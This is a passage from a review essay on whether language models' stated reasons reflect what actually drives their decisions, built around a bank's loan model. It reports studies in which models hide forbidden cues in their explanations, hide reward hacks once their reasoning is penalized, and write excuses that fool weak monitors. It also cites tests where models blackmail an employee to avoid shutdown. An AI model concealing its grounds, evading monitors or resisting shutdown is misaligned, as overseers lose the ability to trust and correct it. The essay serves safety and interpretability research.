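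Mirtaheri and Belkin then removed the responses whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert". They did not do this for the supposed earlier replies, which the prompt never calls a hint. They trained probes on the activations from the remaining responses and tested the probes on new questions. For comparison, they used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as a monitor. It read the question, the hint, the whole reasoning trace and the answer, and judged whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

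Probes applied before the model wrote anything distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as the monitor did after reading everything. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than the monitor, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

The early probes were also tested on a harder task, distinguishing motivated responses from all others, including resistant ones. Their AUC ranged from 65% to 82%, meaning that a probe given one motivated response and one other ranked the motivated one higher 65% to 82% of the time. That is well above chance, but far too unreliable for a bank to conclude that its model rationalized in a particular case.

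The comparison with the monitor was also uneven. Each probe was trained on many labelled examples from the same model, with the same kind of question and hint, whereas the monitor had only a description of the hint. A larger monitor, or one that had been given examples, might have done as well as the probes.

It is also unclear what the probes detected. The hint agrees with the model's own answer in aligned responses and contradicts it in motivated ones. Because the model's own answer is often right, the hint is more often wrong in motivated responses. A probe could do quite well by detecting whether the model represents the hinted option as correct, without detecting anything about rationalization. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the behaviour.

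### Information that is present but not used

The same study shows why finding information inside a model is weak evidence that the model used it. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning correctly identified the option favoured by the hint more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, and they could do so even when the model had ignored the hint. The hint was in the prompt, so it is not surprising that the activations contained a record of it.

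In one example, a probe on Qwen identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning, barely above chance in the middle, and with 95% accuracy near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But this return alone doesn't show that the hint determined the answer, because a model that rejects the hint might also return to it.

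Even when a model's activations reveal whether its reasoning is correct, that information may not help improve the reasoning. *ChainSearch* (2026) gave models an arithmetic task in which they could abandon one approach and try another. Probes could detect from the activations whether the reasoning was correct, but steering the activations toward correctness did not consistently improve the reasoning.

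#### Equal approvals and unequal activations

The bank's problem appears in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary study by two Bank of England researchers in which Gemma-3-12B, a model with 48 layers, decides mortgage applications. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except that one applicant's name was typical of White Americans and the other's of Black Americans. The model had to reply with a single letter for approval or refusal.

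The model approved 27.27% of the applicants with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated name. McNemar's test showed no sign of bias, and the model's confidence in its decisions did not differ noticeably between the two groups.

The activations did differ between the two groups. The average gap grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 units in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses. But the activations as a whole also grow, and the gap was about 1% of their size both in the middle of the model and near the end.

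The researchers used steering to show that the gap could affect decisions. For 32 approved applicants with White-associated names, they pushed the model's activations toward the average for Black-associated names. At the most sensitive layers, a push of 40 times the natural gap turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Pushing the other way did little to turn refusals of applicants with Black-associated names into approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, steering had the most effect on decisions about applicants with Black-associated names. In Llama-3.1-8B, it mainly made the output incoherent.

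To test whether any difference between names would have the same effect, the researchers also steered with the difference between names from the same racial group. This changed far fewer decisions, but that difference was much smaller to begin with, so multiplying it by the same number gave a weaker push. Random pushes of equal size, like those Cox and colleagues used, would have been a better comparison.

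We also learn little about ordinary applications from a push of 40 times the natural gap. Swapping the name in the paired files produced exactly the natural gap, and the approval rates hardly changed. Race was therefore not a reason in this test under the definition of an actual reason, and a refusal letter that did not mention it would not have omitted a reason. An auditor who found the racial signal with a probe and concluded that the model was secretly discriminating would have been wrong.

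Tripathy and Buckmann worry that the signal could start to affect the model's decisions under other conditions. They had another model search for instructions that would produce discrimination without asking for it. The most effective instruction lowered approvals to 10% for Black-associated names, against 37.6% for White-associated ones, but it told the model to take names into account. Of the two best instructions that did not mention names, one produced approval rates of 7.8% and 15.6%, and the other produced barely any gap. The researchers also made the model discriminate by training 5,888 added numbers, in a model with 12 billion. This shows how easily someone could undo the model's fairness, although training can also make a model use information it did not use before.

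### Whether an early decision is a rationalized one

A model can decide early on good grounds, like the experienced adviser who refuses at a glance because of the income. So even if a probe can predict the answer before the reasoning starts, the reasoning may not be only for show. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a study of how models decide whether to refuse a request, also allows that some requests are clear enough to judge immediately.

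Its other results are less reassuring. Later reasoning rarely changed the initial decision. Reasoning also did not consistently make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three of the four models became too willing to comply and the fourth too willing to refuse, so reasoning mostly changed how cautious they were.

Even when a probe can predict a model's answer early, an argument, good or bad, can also change that answer. On the sports questions, the probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers with an AUC of 0.956, but when Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with dots, 52% of the answers they tested changed. The model evidently still needed the text. This was an exception, since removing the reasoning changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models didn't need to reason to spot anachronisms,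 and probes predicted their answers almost perfectly, yet every model changed more than half its answers when the researchers gave it a misleading argument.

Larger models also seem to genuinely change their answers as they reason. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly required recall, probes could read the final answer long before a monitor could tell it from the text, and the models kept writing as if they were undecided. Stopping them once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy. On hard science questions it cut only up to 30%, because the models needed more of the reasoning to reach their answers. The models backtracked or announced a sudden insight almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed a large shift in the internal answer.

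*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds some causal evidence. The researchers steered a model's confidence just after it proposed an answer in its reasoning. Raising confidence made the model less likely to recover from a wrong answer, and lowering confidence made recovery slightly more likely. The effects were small, but they suggest that later reasoning can overturn an early answer if the model's confidence is low enough for it to check the answer.

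#### Telling the cases apart

To find out whether its model rationalizes, the bank would need to know what produces the early leaning and whether anything in the reasoning can change it. It could train a probe to predict refusals before the reasoning starts, then use it on pairs of files that differ only in the address or only in the income to see which change affects the early leaning. The bank could then insert a sound objection into the reasoning, for example that a seasonal worker has earned the same amount every year for eight years, and see whether the decision changes.

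| What moves the early leaning | Does a sound objection change the decision? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes | The model judges by income and can reconsider |
| Income | No | The model judges by income at once, and the trace only reports this |
| Address | Yes | The address creates a first impression that reasoning can correct |
| Address | No | The model decides by address and rationalizes |

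If the address creates an impression that reasoning could correct, the bank should also check how often the model raises objections to it unprompted, because a model that could correct its bias but never does will still wrongly refuse applicants. The address might not influence the model until it chooses which parts of the income record to discuss, so the bank should apply probes at several points in the trace.

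Steering could also help here if the experimenter turned it off partway through. Cox and colleagues suggest turning it off before the final answer, to see whether it affects the answer through the reasoning or directly. Turning it off after the first sentence would be a stricter test of whether the model can recover from a bad start.

### How far the tools can be relied on

Developers need these tools more as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, but now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic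 Vision for Interpretability*.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, according to Lindsey, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such translation tool, which uses two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

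Unlike a probe, this tool can reveal something nobody thought to look for. But its descriptions, like other explanations, may be plausible without being faithful, because the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. A description could help rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings by other methods, including changes to the prompt.

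A bank may not be able to use these tools, because many companies rent their models over the internet and never see the activations. A bank that runs its own model would have to do the same, using counterfactual tests to label the examples on which it trains a probe, and it would need new tests whenever the model changes. The probe could then check every real application and flag suspicious ones, which the bank could rerun through the model with a different address.

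## Training experiments: what reward does to a model's stated reasons

Tests on a finished model can reveal a justification gap but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers have to train a model under a known reward and compare its decisions and explanations before and after training. In the simplest experiments, the reward depends only on the decision. If a gap still opens, scoring the reasons can't have caused it, so these experiments are the baseline for judging a justification reward.

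### A loan model that learned to prefer Canadians

In a preliminary study from 2025, researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to decide on loans. Each invented applicant had an age, sex, education, occupation, nationality, income and yearly expenses. The researchers labelled every Canadian "approve" and every American "reject", regardless of their finances. The model wrote some reasoning and then a recommendation. The researchers rewarded it for matching the label and using the right format, but not for the content of its reasoning.

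The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applicants, its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a factor. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, typically in an opening summary of the applicant, and had appeared almost as often before training. Counting these mentions as acknowledgements would therefore have overstated how often the model acknowledged using nationality.

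One pair of applications differed only in the applicant's nationality. In both, a 65-year-old administrator with a bachelor's degree wanted to borrow $5,000. He earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355, a shortfall of $1,090.

| Fact | Reasoning about the Canadian | Reasoning about the American |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly shortfall | Too small to be a major concern | A sign of financial strain |
| Size of the loan | Small compared with his income | A significant portion of his income |
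| Age | No comment beyond stating it | He may soon retire |
| Recommendation | Approve | Reject |

The model also miscalculated the American's shortfall as $1,190. Like the two decisions about the janitor's motorcycle loan, these look reasonable until a reader compares them.

#### Why the model never mentioned nationality

Chat models may avoid citing nationality because earlier training has taught them that it is an improper ground for a loan decision. To test this, the researchers tried other rules, including some based on more acceptable attributes, such as education and occupation. The model learned almost all of them, but the share of responses that cited the deciding attribute changed little, so impropriety can't be the whole explanation.

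The small changes that did occur depended on what the model wrote before training. Training made the model cite an attribute more often if it had tended to be right when citing it, and less often if it had tended to be wrong. The model had never cited nationality as a reason before training, so there was no such reasoning to strengthen.

The results for the other attributes are less certain because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, had to judge whether each response used the attribute. One rule approved applicants who spent more than they earned. The trained model often called net income important, as it had before training, and the judge counted this as acknowledgement. But the model treated net income inconsistently from one applicant to the next, so these responses didn't really disclose the rule.

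### Whether the loan model used its own reasoning

The model's recommendations could have depended on the applicant's nationality rather than on the reasoning it wrote. To check, the researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality. They switched the nationality in each application, kept the old reasoning, and asked the model for a new recommendation. An unchanged recommendation suggests that the model relied on the reasoning it was given.

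| Reasoning kept from the original response | Recommendations unchanged |
|---|---|
| All of it, with no chance to add more | About 85% |
| All of it, with freedom to continue | 75% |
| The first half, with the rest written anew | About 37% |

The researchers concluded that nationality mostly affected the recommendation through the reasoning. When the model was free to continue, it sometimes reversed itself in a single sentence. For example, after a paragraph about an applicant's precarious finances, it added that his income was relatively high and accepted him.

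One critic argued that the model decided before it started writing and used the reasoning to store its decision, because copying a verdict from nearby text is easier than finding one important word in the application. The reasoning and the nationality always indicated the same verdict during training, so the model lost nothing by relying on the copy. The critic predicted that with longer or more varied training, the model would learn to use the nationality directly and would continue to write plausible reasons that had no effect. The researchers agreed that the reasoning stored the decision, but said they wanted to know what the model learned in this setting, where it did use the reasoning.

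Another reader thought 85% was surprisingly low. The reasoning often ended by concluding, for example, that the applicant was likely to repay the loan, and a model that had just written this should nearly always approve it. The 85% is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on the earlier steps of its reasoning.

The 37% figure is more informative. When the model rewrote the second half, most recommendations followed the new nationality, so the first half had usually not committed it to a decision, and nationality could still influence the later sentences. The model may have decided at once and kept rereading the nationality, or it may have judged each fact more favorably for Canadians. A probe applied before the reasoning began might help distinguish the two. In both cases, nationality influenced the recommendation through reasoning that didn't mention it.

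The loan rule was simple enough for the model to apply without any reasoning. The researchers expect more complex tricks to require explicit steps, and note that stronger models have written out their plans for exploiting flaws in coding tests. The experiment is therefore most informative about decisions that a model can make without reasoning through them.

### Right answers and movable citations

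Citations are a particularly useful kind of stated reason because they tell readers where to check an answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether rewarding correct answers also makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen 2.5 7B with three search agents that other teams had developed from it by reinforcement learning. All three agents were rewarded for correct final answers, and one, R-Search, was also rewarded for steps in its search. None were rewarded for accurate citations.

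Each model answered questions from five passages and had to end every sentence with one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then tested the citations as follows:

1. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer.
2. They added those words to the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited.
3. They ran the model again and checked whether the sentence now cited the altered passage.

For example, the untrained model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

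The table shows the share of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage.

| Questions | Untrained model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The untrained model's citation moved about one time in seven on two of the Wikipedia sets, but much less often on web text. R-Search did worse than the untrained model on web text, and this was the only statistically significant difference in twelve comparisons between an agent and the untrained model. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, so a large improvement is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

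Khan and Bhuyan call these citations unfaithful because they think the model writes its answer first and then attaches whichever passage looks similar. They acknowledge that the model may instead have been following instructions, since the edited cartoon summary did contain the words and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. The first citation, to the article about Ledger, may also have been accurate. The result is better evidence that four words can redirect a citation than that one in seven of the original citations was false.

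Khan and Bhuyan's choice of control also matters. The models always picked the most probable next word, so rerunning an unaltered prompt reproduced the same answer, and any change must have come from the added words. In another version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan added words to passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The untrained model's original answers had cited those passages every time, and its new answers cited them 79–90% of the time, so the added words made it cite them less often.

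The comparison is also limited as evidence about reward. The agents had learned to run their own searches over several steps, but here they had to use passages chosen for them. They also differed from the untrained model in having trained on search data. Including an agent trained on the same data without reinforcement learning would have helped to separate the effect of the data from the effect of reward.

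### Trained habits and contrary principles

Howe and Carroll gave a model instructions that conflicted with what it had learned in training, a conflict that neither the loan model nor the search agents faced. They trained Llama 3 8B, another small chat model, on five tasks. One rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. The other four each rewarded a different preference in everyday choices: safe options, risky options, immediate benefits, or larger delayed benefits. In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt and learned from the best and worst of them. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward depended only on the model's behaviour.

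Howe and Carroll gave each trained model a "constitution", a list of principles that contradicted its training. For instance, a model that had learned to take the immediate benefit was told to favour the long term. The longer a model had trained, the less often it followed the constitution and the more it reinterpreted the principles to fit its trained behaviour. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average grade rose on all five tasks. One researcher also graded 50 responses by hand, and these grades matched Gemini's on 27 responses and came within one point on 46.

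The paired tasks provide the best evidence that the models' reasoning followed their trained habits. Models trained to be cautious found reasons for caution in a constitution written to encourage risk, while models trained to take risks did the reverse. Both groups started from the same model and faced the same choices, so it is hard to attribute their opposite arguments to the questions.

The prompt probably encouraged some of this. On the four choice tasks, it asked the model what it thought was correct before taking it through the principles, which encourages it to defend its first answer. Howe and Carroll also tried a prompt that simply told the model to follow the constitution. Compliance was higher on average, but it still fell during training in most tasks. They ran each experiment only once, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs.

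#### Monitors that read the excuses

Companies often use small, cheap models to check the output of larger ones. Howe and Carroll gave the original Llama 3 8B this job, asking it whether responses followed the constitution. They showed it either the final answer alone or the answer with the reasoning. As training went on, the monitor more often flagged a violation when given only the answer but did not flag the same violation when also given the reasoning.

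The reasoning misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite much less often, on at most 2 of about 60 test cases, however long the model that wrote it had trained. In one of these rare failures, the constitution required the greatest long-term benefit, but the trained model chose the immediate benefit and wrote that it might not need the larger one in a year, and Gemini accepted this reasoning.

No monitor affected the reward in these experiments. If developers had used the small monitor as a scorer, a violation with a good excuse would have received a higher reward than the same violation without one, and training would have favoured the excuses. A more capable scorer would have removed most of that advantage, because these violations were visible in the answers. It would help less with the loan model, because none of that model's individual responses visibly broke a rule.

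### When the reward covers the explanation

Ferreira and colleagues used reward models that read the whole response, including the explanation. Their algebra task gave the model solutions it had been told not to use, and it rewards the same kind of concealment as the invented bank policy that secretly uses the address. In a second task, they told the model not to rely on stereotypes about professions and had it choose a male or female pronoun for sentences such as "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service and products".

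The researchers measured the influence of these forbidden cues with a counterfactual test, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". The model they studied, Llama 3.1 8B, already used the cues before any further training. When it gave its most probable response to each algebra problem, access to the solution raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points but raised the share of all explanations that mentioned using the solution by only 1.6 points.

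#### Picking the best of 16 responses

A reward model can affect what users see even if nobody trains on its scores. Ferreira and colleagues had the model write 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a large reward model scored highest. This leaves the model unchanged, so the results show which of the model's existing responses the reward favours.

| Measure | One response | Best of 16 |
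|---|---|---|
| Algebra: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Algebra: explanations acknowledging the solutions | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Algebra: accuracy gained from the solutions | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: explanations acknowledging stereotypes | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers added by the profession | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |

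In the algebra results, selection seems to have made the model less likely to admit using the forbidden solutions, but not much more reliant on them. The advantage of having the solutions shrank slightly, so accuracy without them must have risen from about 56% to 79%. The reward model was evidently good at recognizing correct work, however the model had arrived at it. It is still worrying that the solutions added 15 points of accuracy while only 1.7% of explanations acknowledged them.

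The pronoun results are clearer evidence of harm. About half the answers were stereotyped when the sentence didn't mention a profession, whether or not the researchers selected the best response. When it did mention one, selection almost tripled the profession's effect, from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgement rose by only 7 points. The reward model apparently gave stereotyped answers high scores as long as the explanations sounded unbiased.

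#### Training on the scores

Ferreira and colleagues also used the scores to train the model. For each training prompt, they sampled ten responses and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. They then applied direct preference optimization, which trains the model to make the higher-scoring response in each pair more likely relative to the lower-scoring one.

They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not mention the cue and the answer was correct (or stereotyped) with the cue but not without it. On the pronoun task, training with the large reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%. With a smaller reward model, the share was 13.2%, almost the same as before training. On the algebra task, the share rose from 24.8% to 27.2% with the large reward model and to 25.7% with the smaller one.

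These figures come from each model's most probable response. The researchers also sampled 16 responses per prompt and took the majority answer. By that measure, the algebra figure rose from 27.2% to about 34% with either reward model. The pronoun figure rose from 14.1% to 25% with the large reward model but fell to 9.8% with the small one.

A reward that covers the explanation therefore doesn't always widen the justification gap. The two reward models came from the same series and were trained on similar preferences, yet they had opposite effects on pronouns. The effect probably depended more on how heavily each model penalized an admitted stereotype and how highly it scored a stereotyped answer than on the fact that it scored the explanation.

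Some of the algebra failures may not involve concealment, because a model that can barely solve a problem may also react to a trivial change in the prompt. Every version of the model would make some such mistakes, so the differences between rows of a comparison are more reliable than the absolute levels.

### Telling the reward model what the explanation omits

Ferreira and colleagues tried to fix this by adding evidence from outside the explanation. Before the reward model scored a response, they ran the prompt again without the forbidden cue. If the answer changed in a way that suggested the model had used the cue, they added a sentence to the response saying that it had. The reward model usually gave the response a lower score with this sentence added.

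They tried two rules for adding the confession. Under the simple rule, they added it whenever the two answers differed. Under the strict rule, they added it only when the answer was correct (or stereotyped) with the cue but not without it. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations after training, again for each model's most probable response.

| Reward used in training | Algebra | Pronouns |
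|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Small reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Small reward model, simple rule | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| Small reward model, strict rule | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| Large reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Large reward model, simple rule | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Large reward model, strict rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The repair worked well on pronouns, cutting the share of unfaithful explanations by about 40% or more. On algebra, the strict rule helped a little and the simple rule hardly at all. The same pattern appeared when the researchers only selected the best of 16 responses. With the large reward model, the strict rule removed 41% of the cue's effect on algebra and 71% on pronouns, compared with 9% and 32% for the simple rule.

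The simple rule probably flags cheating where there is none. Algebra answers can change for many reasons, but the rule counts it as cheating when a model gives one wrong answer with the solution present and a different wrong answer without it. The strict rule avoids that mistake but can be applied only when the correct answer is known. A bank training a model on old loans would know who repaid, but it would not know this for new applications.

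The method adds the confession to every response that seems to depend on the cue, including those that already admit using it, so it doesn't directly reward candour. It removes most of the advantage of hiding the cue, which makes the easiest way to a high score to stop using the cue. Acknowledgement typically rose compared with ordinary training, but the main aim was to change what the model based its decision on. To get a model to disclose a permitted influence, a developer would need a different rule that lowered the score only if the explanation left the influence out.

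Each check requires only one extra response but, like any counterfactual test, it works only for a cue that someone already suspects. A model trained this way might also stop using the address and start using the applicant's old school instead, and its response would not disclose this.

### A penalty that fell on the reasoning by accident

Developers can also change a model's stated reasons without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

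Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

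A rough calculation shows what happened to the number of hacks. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks and the 26% increase applies to hacks as a whole:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned hacks increased about fourfold, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The use of hacking-related words fell by much more, so the model may have discussed the hacks it still mentioned more briefly or in blander words. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious terms would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

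In a comparable Google run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is some evidence that the model in the original run did not stop mentioning hacks just because they had become routine, although two runs are too few to rule out chance. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

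The finding agrees with earlier experiments. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that models penalized for the content of their reasoning can learn to hide their misbehaviour. In the experiment that inspired the loan study, Farquhar and colleagues made a model rewrite each applicant's profile without the nationality, and used a detector to enforce this. The model then had to decide from the rewritten profile alone. When rewarded for the final decision, it learned to write favourable profiles for one nationality and unfavourable ones for the other, so nationality still influenced its decisions.

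### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Comparing these results with each other can't show how much a justification reward contributes, because the models, tasks and scorers were all different. A better experiment would train copies of one model on the same loan files, with the same hidden cue, and change only the reward. Suppose the address is forbidden but predicts repayment well, as in the invented bank. The experiment would have four arms:

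| Arm | Reward |
|---|---|
| Outcome | O |
| Justification | S |
| Both | O + wS |
| Both with a causal check | O + wS − pC |

O is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, S is the scorer's mark for the letter, and w is the weight on that mark. C is 1 if changing the address would change the decision and the letter doesn't say so, and p is the penalty. The model before training would serve as a fifth comparison, with no reward.

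The scorer's input must not include whether the applicant repaid the loan. Otherwise the scorer could give higher marks to letters that defend correct decisions, and S would partly reward the outcome. The reward models that Ferreira and colleagues used did favor explanations of correct decisions, so it is hard to say how much of their effect came from judging the explanation. The causal check would also need to run each file several times so that it did not penalize decisions that changed by chance.

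After training, the researchers would run a counterfactual test of the address on every arm, using new files, and compare the acknowledgement rates among the pairs in which the decision changed. Comparing the "outcome" and "both" arms would show what the justification reward added.

| Effect of the address | Acknowledgement when it matters | What the justification reward did |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Same or higher | Made the stated reasons more genuine |
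| Same | Lower | Improved the rationalization |
| Same | Higher | Made the model more candid, without changing its grounds |
| Smaller | Lower | Reduced reliance on the address but hid what remained |

The last result would be the hardest to judge, because fewer applicants could receive a misleading letter even as the acknowledgement rate fell. Suppose that under the outcome reward, the address changes 12% of decisions and the letters acknowledge its influence in an eighth of those cases. The letters would then omit that influence in 10.5% of all files. If the justification reward reduced the influence to 6% of decisions but ended all acknowledgement, the letters would omit it in 6% of files.

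To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acknowledgement from 25% to 12.5%, each arm of the experiment would need about 150 pairs in which the decision changed. If the address changed 12% of decisions, that would mean about 1,250 pairs of files per arm. Each arm would also need several training runs, because two runs with the same reward can turn out differently.

#### What the existing studies cover

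The studies fill the four arms unevenly.

| Study | Outcome | Justification | Both | Both with a causal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan study | Yes | | | |
| Khan and Bhuyan | Yes | | | |
| Howe and Carroll | Yes | | | |
| Google | Comparison run | | Accidental penalty | |
| Ferreira and colleagues | | | Yes | Yes |

Google's two runs come closest to comparing the first and third arms. But the accidental penalty discouraged talk of shortcuts without rewarding good reasons, so the runs test only the part of a justification reward that discourages admitting shortcuts. Ferreira and colleagues compared the third and fourth arms directly, although their check penalized any use of the cue, even when the explanation disclosed it.

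None of these five studies rewarded justifications alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues did when they trained reward models, and the models' verdicts stopped matching their reasons. However, they didn't plant a hidden cue that would show what the verdicts depended on instead.

Researchers could fill these gaps using the algebra task, which already has forbidden solutions, counterfactual prompts and a method for counting acknowledgements. They could take the sampled responses that Ferreira and colleagues ranked with a reward model, rank them by correctness alone, and train a copy of the model on the resulting pairs. For another copy, they could rank the explanations with a scorer that doesn't know the correct answers.

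## Training experiments: teaching reasons and rewarding reliance on them

Instead of marking its advisers' letters, a bank could give new advisers old files in which a good colleague worked through each decision, or check whether advisers use the reasons they write down. Developers have tried both approaches with language models.

### Refusals with and without reasons

In 2025 Anthropic tested models on invented dilemmas. In one, a model read company emails showing that an employee was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed him.

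Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged its rate of misconduct over three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first had Claude respond to thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well, and trained the model to imitate them. The average rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

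They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI, act openly and oppose deception. They again kept only the responses without misconduct and deleted the instruction before training. These responses included ethical discussion more often, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
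| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice about other people's dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice before its final rewriting | 19% |

*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, describes the better responses as rewrites of the earlier ones. According to the full account, the better responses were new, so they may have differed in the model's actions as well as its reasons. In one, the model planned to document a problem, object openly to an unfair rule and use the proper channels. Another model could copy those habits without adopting the ethics behind them.

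Kutasov and colleagues also tried using a reward model to choose the training responses. This worked even less well than keeping every response without misconduct. They believe the reward model poorly captured how a model should behave in these dilemmas. Using the same reward model to reward justifications could have had the same weakness.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The advice in the last two rows of the table came from a small "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asked what share of the network should be open to action by automated defences without human approval. The model declined to choose a number. It recommended finding out why an automated response had once cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggested automating only measures that were easy to reverse.

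Kutasov and colleagues found that training on 3 million tokens of such advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The advice also produced the best score on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, where training on test-like dilemmas had brought no improvement.

In the last step of making the dataset, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have) and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, which Kutasov and colleagues describe as nineteen times higher. The unrewritten responses were also advice written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so including reasons was evidently not enough. But the rewriting could have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate the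 two effects.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes similar training on Gemini 3 Flash. The model improved on all four safety tests, each quite unlike the training conversations. In one, it had to act as a therapist without endorsing a client's delusions.

### The same choices for different reasons

A cleaner experiment would keep the demonstrated choices the same and change only the reasons for them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, did this by adding a stage to training:

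1. The model learns to predict ordinary text, as usual.
2. It trains on invented documents that discuss its "model spec", a statement of how it should behave and why.
3. It trains on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

In a small test, Li and colleagues used demonstrations of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They wrote one spec that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability and another that explained them by a fondness for American things. For each spec, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about it, then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. These preferences were weaker in models trained only on the documents, so the models had apparently combined the explanation with the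 examples.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on dilemmas about blackmail and similar misconduct, using a spec that explained why a fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on demonstrations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced misconduct to 48% and 14%, respectively. With far more demonstrations, the second model did about as well without the documents as with them.

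#### Rules and explanations

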